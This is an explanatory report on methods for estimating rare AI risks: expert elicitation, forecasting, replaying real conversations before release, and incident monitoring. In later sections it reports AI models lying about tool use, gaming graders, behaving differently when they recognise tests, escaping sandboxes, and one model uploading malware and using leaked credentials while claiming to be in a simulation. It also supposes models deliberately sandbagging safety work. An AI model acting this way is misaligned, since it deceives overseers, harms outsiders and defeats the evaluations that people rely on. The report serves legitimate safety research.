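Suppose that an expert gives 90% intervals for ten such questions, and only five intervals contain the true value. A well-calibrated expert would miss each with a probability of 10%. If the questions are independent, the probability of five or more misses is

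Σ from *k* = 5 to 10 of [10! / (*k*! (10 − *k*)!)] × 0.1^*k* × 0.9^(10−*k*) ≈ 0.0016

Suppose an expert gives 90% intervals for ten quantities whose true values are known, and five of those values fall outside the intervals. A well-calibrated expert would miss five or more less than 0.2% of the time, so this expert is almost certainly overconfident. Milder overconfidence is harder to detect. A well-calibrated expert has a 7% chance of missing three or more, so three misses are weak evidence. Failing the test at the 5% level takes at least four misses, and an expert whose 90% intervals contain the true value only 70% of the time in the long run has about a 35% chance of missing that many.

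Cooke's full score also checks the middle estimates. If an expert is well calibrated, about 5% of true values should fall below the lowest quantile, 45% between the lowest and the middle, 45% between the middle and the highest, and 5% above the highest. Experts whose intervals always contain the truth still score badly if their middle estimates are always too low. The accuracy score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would deviate from these percentages at least this much by chance.

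The model also rewards informativeness, which measures how narrowly an expert's probabilities are concentrated. An expert who says that a percentage lies between 0 and 100 is always right but adds nothing. Each expert's weight is

weight = accuracy score × informativeness score

and experts whose accuracy falls below a cutoff get no weight at all. Accuracy dominates because it varies far more than informativeness does. Even without a cutoff, an expert with an accuracy of 0.0016 and an informativeness of 3 would get only about 1% as much weight as one with scores of 0.5 and 1.

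*Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) analyzed 49 studies with 516 experts. Only 133 of the experts passed this test at the 5% level, but most studies had at least one who did.

### Does weighting the experts help?

Colson and Cooke tested whether these weights are better than counting every expert equally. In each of 33 studies, they set the weights using 80% of the known-answer questions and scored the combined forecast on the rest, repeating this for every possible 80/20 split. The weighted forecast scored better in 26 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this strong would occur about once in 1,000 times.

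The weighted forecast's advantage over the equal-weight forecast looked much larger when the researchers scored both on the questions they had used to set the weights. Its score was typically 3.4 times as high on those questions, but only 1.4 times as high on questions left out of the weighting. In the larger set of studies, Cooke and colleagues found that weighting beat equal weights in 42 of 49. It gave narrower, more informative ranges, but its average accuracy score was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights. This may be a bad trade for a safety decision, because a narrower range is more likely to leave out the rare, severe outcome.

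The weights given to experts can also depend heavily on which questions the analyst asks. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 known-answer questions, eight experts received weight under at least one way of dividing the questions. For seven of those eight, the weight ranged from zero to 100%, depending on the division.

A more basic objection is that known-answer questions may not resemble the unknown one. Colson and Cooke had to test the weights on other known-answer questions because researchers can rarely observe the quantities they want to know. Grigore, Peters and colleagues (2016), in *A comparison of two methods for expert elicitation in health technology assessments*, call the selection of suitable questions "notoriously difficult". They cite one medical study in which the weights would have left only 2 of 18 experts with any influence, and another in which the combined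 answer varied so much with the question used that the researchers returned to equal weights.

The score also assumes that the questions are independent. One new hacking tool could lead to surprising answers to ten questions about this year's cyberattacks, and a well-calibrated expert could miss most of them. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) simulated panels of eight experts answering 20 related questions. The standard score penalized well-calibrated experts. Even with a corrected score, optimization gave nearly all the weight to one or two of the eight experts.

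An analyst could test security experts by asking how many software flaws researchers reported last year. Good answers would show that the experts know their field and its uncertainties, but would be weak evidence that they can judge how often an AI model will sabotage its developer, because none of them has had a chance to learn that from experience.

### The Reactor Safety Study

The American nuclear industry has a long record to compare with an early estimate of accident risk. In the 1970s regulators wanted to know how likely a serious reactor accident was, but too few had happened to calculate a rate. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, a history from the American Nuclear Society, reports that previous estimates had been wildly inconsistent. It quotes the doubts of Stephen Hanauer, an official at the Atomic Energy Commission: "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know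 how?"

The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400, used event trees and fault trees to estimate the risk of reactor accidents. Event trees start from an initial fault and follow what happens as each safety system works or fails. Fault trees work backward from a failure to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it. The analysts estimated a probability for each part of the trees, using equipment records where possible and judgment elsewhere, and combined these into an overall risk. They put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, and the uncertainty in their accident probabilities at roughly a factor of five in either direction.

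In 1978 *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, by Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, criticized the uncertainty stated in the Reactor Safety Study. Harold Lewis, the panel's chairman, said in an interview on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that the panel had no reason to believe the study overstated or understated the risk, but was sure that it "greatly understated the uncertainty". The panel still commended the method. The industry's research institute, EPRI, replied in *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* that the study could be too optimistic by a factor of less than four, and was more likely too pessimistic. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission sided with Lewis. WISE International, an antinuclear group, quotes the Commission's statement that it no longer regarded the study's estimate of overall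 risk as reliable.

That was in January 1979. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. American power reactors had by then operated for roughly 500 reactor-years, and the study's figure implied about a 2.5% chance of a core melt in that time. No American power reactor has melted since, and the total is now close to 5,000 reactor-years. One melt in 5,000 reactor-years is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one per 200,000 reactor-years to one per 900. This range includes the study's estimate but also rates more than 20 times higher, so after half a century we still can't tell from the American record whether the estimate was right.

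The accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima destroyed five reactor cores in about 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide, or one per 4,000 reactor-years. That is five times the study's rate, but the comparison is loose because the study covered American designs and Chernobyl's was very different. Three of the five cores melted at Fukushima after a single tsunami disabled the plant's backup power. If they are counted as one event, the rate falls to about one per 7,000. Fukushima also shows that multiplying the failure rates of backup systems can be very misleading when one wave can flood them together.

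The study did better at identifying how accidents happen. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe, but the analysts found that small leaks and human errors contributed more to the risk. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open and leaked coolant. The operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling.

### Asking experts about AI

A benchmark score measures what a model can do on a test, but not how much harm it could cause. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, asked experts to link the two for one part of a cyberattack on a large company. They told the experts to assume that a criminal group had a 25% chance of developing and deploying its malware without AI, a figure from professional forecasters in another study. The experts then estimated the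 group's chance of success if it could use a language model.

The researchers described the model's ability by the hardest task it could solve from Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles. They used five puzzles, with the fastest human teams' solve times ranging from 7 minutes to 5.5 hours. For each puzzle, the experts had 7.5 minutes to read the material and answer, 5 minutes to discuss it in one of two groups, and 2.5 minutes to revise their answers. The protocol, called IDEA, uses discussion to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, and does not require agreement.

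The experts estimated that the models available at the time raised the chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%. For a model that could solve the hardest puzzles, they estimated a 40% to 65% chance. Only five experts answered every question, because two left halfway through and the researchers excluded two others who had misunderstood the question.

Their answers for the second-hardest puzzle show what discussion did.

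| | First estimates | Estimates after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 55%, 40%, 60% | 60%, 55%, 60% |
| Group B | 35%, 32% | 33%, 33% |

The experts' estimates converged within each group, but the gap between the groups' averages grew from 18 percentage points to 25. If the researchers had convened only one group, its agreement would have looked reassuring. Group A thought that many criminals lack technical skill and would gain a lot from a model that could solve such puzzles. Group B thought that real malware development is much messier than an isolated puzzle, and that few criminals know how to use a model well.

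Murray and colleagues think it is useful to expose this disagreement because researchers can then investigate it. They recommend directly measuring how much a model helps people carry out a realistic task. Until someone does, the disagreement will affect any larger calculation that uses these estimates. The two groups' averages differ by a factor of about 1.8. If experts disagreed that much about each of the scenario's three probabilities, the products would differ by a factor of nearly six.

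A full risk model also takes a lot of the experts' time. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses the same protocol for models with tens of quantities, each estimated at five levels of AI capability. With 30 quantities, each expert would have to give 150 estimates and then revise them.

### Language models as the experts

Lorenz and Fritz replaced the human panel with language models. They gave one model five personas, such as a malware analyst and a threat intelligence analyst, and had another copy summarize the answers anonymously between rounds.

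To check accuracy, the researchers hid one AI agent's success rate on a cybersecurity benchmark and asked the panel to estimate it from the other agents' results. Across three benchmarks, panels based on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by an average of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other results. The panels lost most of their accuracy when the researchers hid the names of the agents and the benchmark, so they were using relevant knowledge about the agents and not only patterns in the numbers.

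The panels were worse at judging their own uncertainty. The ranges they considered plausible contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

Lorenz and Fritz also repeated Murray and colleagues' study. The GPT-5.1 panel differed from Group A by an average of 5 percentage points, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6. This shows that the model can reproduce one plausible human opinion, but nobody knows which group was right. In a repeat of a sea-level study, the panels' estimates were close to the human experts' on some near-term questions but diverged on longer-term ones. Under strong warming, the panels' estimate of the ice sheets' contribution to sea level by 2050 was about 65 millimeters, roughly half the human estimate.

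Giving the same model different personas adds few independent opinions. In a study of ransomware, personas running on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points on average before discussion and 0.5 after. The same persona on different models differed by 4.8 points before discussion and 4.4 after. To judge how uncertain an estimate is, an analyst should therefore compare the answers different models give before discussion.

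The written reasons helped the researchers find a mistake. One question was about how much victims pay when they do pay a ransom, which was about $550,000 before language models. The panels' estimates were far too low because four of the five personas in each panel had multiplied this amount by the 30% chance that a victim pays at all. After the researchers clarified the question, the GPT-5.1 panel's estimates were within 6% of the human experts' median.

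Jackson and colleagues raise a further problem with using language models to assess AI risk. The model making the assessment is built in the same way as the AI it assesses, so both may have the same blind spots, and a capable model might recognize the purpose of the question and slant its answer. They recommend combining the method with human judgment and other evidence rather than ruling it out.

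### Forecasting tournaments

Tournaments score forecasters on questions whose answers will later be known. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament included 80 superforecasters, people with proven records of accurate forecasting, and 89 experts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. They forecast near-term events and the chance of global catastrophes, and earned rewards for both accuracy and persuasive reasons.

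The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on the 38 near-term questions that had answers by mid-2025. Groups that are equally accurate on such questions can still disagree widely about catastrophes. In another of the institute's projects, 22 people who disagreed about AI tried to find out why. The concerned group, all experts, gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, while the skeptical group, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%.

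AI systems now forecast near-term events about as well as the best people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported this in July 2026 for the institute's own benchmark. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) reports a similar comparison by the forecasting platform Metaculus on questions from May to August 2026. A team of ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in spring 2026, down from 20 points a year earlier.

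### Why a good record says little about one in a million

People and AI systems that forecast well on questions that resolve within months are mostly good at telling a 20% chance from a 60% chance. A few hundred questions are enough to measure that skill, but far too few to check whether a forecaster's one-in-a-million estimates are accurate.

If a forecaster assigns a probability of 1 in a million to each of 1,000 independent events whose true probability is 1 in 10,000, there is about a 90% chance that none of them happens. The forecaster then has a perfect record despite being wrong by a factor of 100. By the rule of three, about 3 million such events would have to be observed, with none happening, to show with 95% confidence that the true probability is no higher than 1 in a million.

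Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens doesn't help either. If the risk is constant over time, the concerned group's forecast of a 20% chance by 2100 means a chance of about 0.9% in any three years. Three years without a catastrophe would therefore lower confidence in that forecast, relative to the skeptics', only from 50% to 49.8%.

Forecasting near-term events and estimating very small risks require different knowledge. A forecaster can often predict next month's events from the rate of similar past events, but an estimate of one in a million depends mainly on whether the analyst has thought of every way the event could occur. Suppose a panel gives that estimate, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it overlooked something that makes the true risk 1 in 100. That possibility alone contributes a risk of 1 in 100,000, ten times the panel's figure.

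### False precision and the need to decide

Critics argue that people will mistake a number produced this way for a measurement. Jackson and colleagues report that workshop participants worried that detailed models built on sparse data may give "a false sense of accuracy". A model also leaves out scenarios nobody thought of, so its total may be only a lower bound on the risk. This makes it poorly suited to showing that a system is safe enough to release.

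Defenders reply that someone has to decide whether to release a system, and that refusing to state a probability makes the judgment behind that decision harder to examine. If experts give a number and their reasons, others can find an error, as Lorenz and Fritz did with the ransom question, or see that the decision doesn't depend on the exact value.

Grigore and colleagues needed to know how often a rare complication of prostate cancer treatment leads to paralysis. The original analysis had treated every value from 0 to 100% as equally likely. With estimates from six clinicians, the new treatment cost between £162,600 and £175,500 for each additional year of healthy life, depending on the method, far above the £30,000 threshold used in the analysis. The estimates also reduced the calculated value of doing more research by 74% to 86%. That reduction is less convincing because it depends on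 how sure the clinicians were, and the study had only one question with a known answer to check them against.

The defenders are right that a rough number can be useful, but the nuclear record supports the critics on how far to trust it. An estimate accurate to within a factor of ten can show which of two risks deserves attention first, but not that a behavior occurs less than once in a million conversations.

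### What to ask experts for

When a test has produced no failures, experts can supply a prior, or starting level of confidence. The conclusion depends heavily on this prior, so a developer should ask the experts what range they can defend and use the low end.

Experts can also list ways a system might fail, and the list may be useful even if their probability estimates are poor. Testers can write scenarios for each failure mode or make sure that an importance sampling proposal covers it. To find more failure modes, the developer can have several groups write their lists separately before comparing them.

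Finally, experts can give a range, which should include their disagreement. Suppose a developer would withhold a model if it gave criminals more than a 50% chance of success with their malware. For a model that can solve the second-hardest puzzle, the average of the five experts' final answers is 48%, just low enough for release. But Group A's average is 58% and Group B's is 33%, so the decision depends on whether skill at hacking puzzles predicts skill at writing malware, and the developer could test that before release.

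## Replaying and watching real use of AI systems

A company with a popular chatbot has millions of real conversations with its earlier models. It can replay these with a new model before release, then watch how the new model behaves after release. In both cases, it doesn't have to guess what people will ask.

### Deployment simulation

Williams and colleagues call their replay method deployment simulation. It has five steps.

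1. Choose recent conversations at random. Keep each one up to a particular user message and delete the rest.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody was tracking.
4. Use a grader to count how often each known kind occurs, and record these rates as forecasts. The grader's instructions must stay the same from then on.
5. After release, run the same grader on the new model's real conversations and compare the results with the forecasts.

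The simulation stops after one reply, so it cannot show how the user would have responded. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior, including producing hateful content and falsely claiming to have finished a task. They left out business customers, outside software that uses the models, conversations with attached files, and users who had not agreed to let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The forecasts therefore cover only part of real use, which may not be the riskiest part.

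For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered a first set of forecasts before release. They then improved the simulation and registered a second set after release, but before anyone on the team had looked at the real rates.

### How accurate the forecasts were

When the real rate of a behavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, deployment simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases (92%). A set of difficult prompts, which OpenAI had collected because they made earlier models misbehave, did so in 7 of 13 (54%).

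Much of this gap comes from extremist content. The difficult prompts on this topic produced no failures from any model, so they wrongly predicted no change all three times. The simulation also had little evidence about extremism, since a rate of 1 in 100,000 means only two flagged replies in 200,000 conversations. Excluding extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the difficult prompts in 7. When rates changed by less than a factor of 1.5, the simulation was right in 8 of 14 cases and the difficult prompts in 9.

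Across 60 combinations of behavior and model, the forecasts and the real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easier to get here because some of the behaviors are over 100 times as common as others, and common behaviors usually stay common. For GPT-5.4, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 between forecasts and real rates, while reusing the real rates of the previous model, GPT-5.2, gives about 0.87.

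In their own test, the researchers also found no overall gain from the simulation over reusing the previous rates. The simulation had a better logarithmic score for 11 of the 20 behaviors, but not on average (*p* = 0.66). If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favorable to the simulation would occur by chance about two-thirds of the time.

A few behaviors largely determined the average. The table shows six of the 20, in cases per 100,000 replies.

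| Behavior | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would misreport its use of tools about three times as often as GPT-5.2. It also predicted that calculator hacking would become much rarer, but the rate tripled, to 21 times the forecast.

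Williams and colleagues point out that for 8 of the 11 behaviors whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation came closer to the new rate than the previous rate did. But this comparison chooses cases by their outcome, which is the mistake behind the forecaster's dilemma. A method that always predicts "no change" will do badly on behaviors chosen because they changed, and a developer deciding whether to release a model doesn't yet know which behaviors will change.

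Sorting the behaviors by forecast is fairer. Eight of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor of at least 1.5. Five of those eight correctly predicted the direction of change. The other three, for harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking, predicted a decrease, but the behavior became more common.

A developer can avoid some of these false reassurances by comparing one simulated rate with another, because any error that affects both equally cancels out. For example, the forecast of 36.5 for harassment is close to GPT-5.2's simulated rate of 37.6, so the simulation predicted almost no change. Comparing the forecast with GPT-5.2's real rate of 56.0 would make it look like a large fall.

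### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real one, or because the old conversations differ from those the new model will have. The researchers separated the two by also replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations after its release. The total error is then the product of two ratios:

forecast / real rate = (rate on old conversations / rate on own conversations) × (rate on own conversations / real rate)

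The first ratio on the right measures the effect of using old conversations, because only the conversations differ. The second measures the effect of the environment, because the model and the source of the conversations are the same. The two errors can cancel. If old conversations double the rate and the environment halves it, the forecast is correct by luck.

Most of the largest errors came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Chance cannot explain the error for calculator hacking, since at the real rate, 200,000 replies would have contained about 70 cases. The researchers suspect the main cause was running the model through a different system from the one ChatGPT uses. They have since corrected this.

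A developer can calculate this split only after release, because it requires the new model's own conversations. Before release, the developer could measure the environment's effect on the old model and adjust the new forecast to match. For the nine kinds of harmful content with suitable published figures, this adjustment would have improved four of the GPT-5.4 forecasts, worsened four and left one about the same.

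The age of the conversations may matter too. The rate of a behavior often varied more while one model was in use than from one model to the next, though OpenAI also changed the models' instructions during that time. Williams and colleagues now think the most recent conversations may give better forecasts than conversations from the longer periods they used.

### Searching for new kinds of misbehavior

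A grader counts only the behaviors its instructions describe, so the third step of deployment simulation is an automated search of the simulated replies for new ones. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers later found that this search would have revealed it before release.

For GPT-5.4, they predicted that no new kind of misbehavior would occur in more than about 1 in 35,000 replies. Their search of 700,000 real conversations found none. A behavior occurring at that rate would appear 20 times on average, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. With up to ten new kinds, the chance that any of them would appear fewer than ten times is at most 5%.

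This bound assumes that the search detects every new kind of behavior that appears at least ten times. The evidence for that assumption comes from one fairly common behavior, calculator hacking. Even if the assumption holds, a new kind just below the threshold could occur about 28,000 times in a billion replies.

### Replaying public conversations

Outside researchers cannot normally see private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tested whether WildChat could serve as a substitute. They had each of three models write new final replies to 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on these replies differed from the real rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. In 63.9% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat forecasts were right about which would do better.

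Outsiders usually cannot read a model's full chain of thought either, which OpenAI's graders use to judge behaviors such as lying about tools. Without it, the average error for these behaviors rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance.

Even with an error of this size, an outsider can distinguish a behavior that occurs once in 1,000 replies from one that occurs once in 100,000. But WildChat contains conversations with ChatGPT, so it may predict the behavior of OpenAI's models better than that of other companies' models. It is also poorly suited to predicting the behavior of agents, which do much of their work through tools.

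### Models that recognize a test

A language model may learn to recognize tests, without anyone intending it, and behave differently during them. Doctors and engineers can usually assume that observation does not change what they are measuring. A tumor, for example, doesn't shrink because a radiologist is looking at it. Volkswagen's diesel cars were an exception, because their software was designed to recognize official emissions tests and reduce pollution only during them. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads.

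Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They gave complete transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They also searched the original model's chain of thought for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how people are overseeing or judging the model.

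| Source of transcripts | Detector calls it a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking (cheating on a task) | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

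Across all the traditional tests, including two not shown here, the detector classified 98.9% to 100% of transcripts as tests. It relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". The real conversations it misclassified as tests came mostly from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

The detector's results show that the clues were present, but not that GPT-5.2 noticed them while it was working. The model mentioned being in an alignment test in only about a quarter of the tests for scheming, though a model may notice a test without writing that down. A monitor that read the transcripts judged that metagaming influenced the model's decisions far more in alignment tests than in simulated use. To measure that influence directly, the researchers would have to change the clues and see whether the model's behavior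 changed.

A model that is often dangerous can look safe if it recognizes tests. Suppose it misbehaves in 1 in 1,000 tasks that it classifies as real and never in a test it recognizes. If it recognizes 99% of tests, the measured rate will be 1 in 100,000. To support a claim that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000, the developer would need about 300,000 tests without misbehavior instead of the usual 3,000, because only 1 test in 100 provides evidence.

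Replaying real conversations removes most of the obvious clues that a model is being tested. But the detector's task was to distinguish tests from real use, not replays from originals, so the similar rates of 5.1% and 5.4% don't show that replays are indistinguishable from originals. A model with information about deployment simulation could use other clues, such as outdated conversations or odd tool results.

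#### When a model mistakes reality for a test

The opposite mistake, taking a real environment for a simulation, can also be dangerous. In the four security incidents described earlier, Claude's instructions wrongly stated that it had no internet access. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. In its chain of thought, the model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation.

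To test whether this belief explained the model's actions, Anthropic restarted it from various points in the transcript and changed the evidence it was given. Stronger signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that were given each piece of evidence without the earlier conversation were much more likely to recognize it as real. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased toward whatever would let it continue.

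Rerunning an incident can also show how much its outcome depended on luck. In another incident, an internal research model stopped its attack once it identified the target as real, but it kept attacking in most of Anthropic's reruns.

The company then built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. They might behave better on a real system, or they might mistake a real system for a simulation, as Mythos 5 seemed to do. The 30% figure could therefore overestimate or underestimate how often they would act harmfully on a real system.

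### Replaying the work of agents

Agents are harder to replay than chatbots because their actions affect other systems. An agent may read files, run programs and send requests hundreds of times during one task. The files and websites it used may have changed since, and giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore used a second language model to produce the results the tools would have returned. They tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI employees. The second model had access to the original results, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results, and read-only versions of network services.

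Realism was tested by showing another language model a real and a simulated version of the same work and asking it to pick the real one. Without the extra information, the simulated version was mistaken for the real one only 11.6% of the time. With all of the extra information, the rate was 49.5%, almost exactly what guessing would give. GPT-5.4 also misbehaved at similar rates in simulation and in real use.

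In that last comparison, GPT-5.4 was replaying its own tasks, so the original tool results were a good guide to what the tools should return. They would be less helpful for a new model that approached the task differently. A simulation also reflects its designers' assumptions about the environment. If they believe that an agent has no internet access, the simulated tools will probably refuse every connection, and the test will not show what the agent would do if the connection worked, as it did in the Claude incidents.

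### Failures too rare to replay

Replay can still miss rare failures. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, there is about a 90% chance that a million replayed conversations won't include it. OpenAI recommends continuing to look for such failures with targeted methods, such as attacks by testers.

Williams and colleagues suggest stratified sampling as an improvement but have not tested it. The developer would replay more conversations of the kinds most likely to contain failures, then reweight the results to match real use. Suppose that one in 10 million conversations contains a failure, and that 90% of failures occur in the 1% of conversations that concern computer security. If 500,000 of a million replayed conversations came from this group, those 500,000 would contain 4.5 failures on average. A million conversations chosen at random would contain an average of only 0.1.

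This works only if the developer knows where failures are likely. If the developer expects them elsewhere but they occur in conversations about tax returns, the new sample will contain fewer of them than a random one. Old conversations may also lack the trigger. People may ask a more capable model to do things they never asked of its predecessor, and reweighting can't add requests that are missing from the records.

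### What developers have found by watching

Watching real use can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work on tasks for long periods. When a limited number of employees used it, the company saw new kinds of failure that its tests had missed. It paused access, built new tests from these failures, added monitoring of whole tasks, and restored limited access.

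Limited early use lets a company respond to a failure before it affects many people, but only if the company notices it quickly. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several kinds of unintended action, including running commands on an outside server and getting around restrictions on data. Anthropic says the cases it has identified so far had minimal real-world impact.

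In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On July 18, 2026, it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip claiming to have seen someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude's instructions prohibited actions such as creating accounts and making purchases, but not submitting forms.

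Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days later, and told the police in early October. The police called the two-month delay "unacceptable". According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), they had not noticed the problem because the website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. Without Anthropic's search, the incident might never have been discovered.

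A 72-day delay would matter far more in a widely used product, where a failure that happens 1,000 times a day would happen 72,000 times in that time.

Anthropic switched off live internet access for its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior. Bot Mutiny reports that the company's new tools blocked all the described cases in testing. This is a useful minimum requirement, but the developers already knew about these cases, so the result is only weak evidence of how many unknown ones the tools would catch.

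#### Failures that look like ordinary mistakes

Some misbehavior involves no obviously forbidden action. If an agent deliberately does poor work, a monitor that reads only one transcript may be unable to distinguish this from an honest failure.

A developer could instead give the model matched coding tasks that differ only in their stated purpose. The model might, for example, complete 50% of the tasks when the instructions describe the work as product development, but only 40% when they describe it as safety research.

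This comparison would reveal a change in behavior without anyone labeling transcripts. If the tasks were independent, about 400 in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size. But the method cannot find rare sabotage. If a model deliberately failed in only 1 in 10,000 tasks, its success rate would fall by at most 0.01 percentage points, and detecting that would take about 400 million tasks per group.

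### Why incident counts are lower bounds

A confirmed incident is good evidence that a behavior can happen, but a count of incidents usually understates how often it happens. The number that a company reports depends on four quantities:

reported incidents = actual incidents × share of activity searched × share of those incidents that the search flags × share of flagged incidents that people recognize and report

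If each of the three shares is one half, four reported incidents imply 32 actual ones. Companies rarely know any of the three.

The share of activity searched can be lower than a company believes, as Anthropic found when its first search for unauthorized access missed the fourth incident. Searching more transcripts also does not help if the monitor fails to detect the incidents in them. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads the model's reasoning, and it caught every incident except the Mythos 5 one, which it missed because it accepted the model's claim that the environment was simulated.

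Some incidents come to light only because the model reveals them. The newsletter thezvi discusses cases in which OpenAI's models escaped restricted environments, and observes that they mostly did so to report that they had finished a task. Models may also escape for other reasons without leaving any sign that people would notice, in which case the known incidents would be the least secretive ones.

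People must also decide what counts as an incident. In October, Anthropic reported other unintended actions that it considered much less severe than the four security incidents. A count could include or leave out these less severe actions.

An automated grader may give a rate that is too high or too low, but a count of incidents that people have carefully confirmed can be too high only if they confirmed some by mistake.

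Incident counts are also a poor way to compare companies or follow trends, because companies search differently. If one company searches all its transcripts and another searches a tenth, the first could report more incidents even if its models are safer. If a company reports four incidents one year and eight the next, its models may have become more dangerous, people may have used them more, or its monitors may have improved. To distinguish these explanations, the company could rerun its current monitor on a random sample of the previous year's transcripts and compare rates per task.
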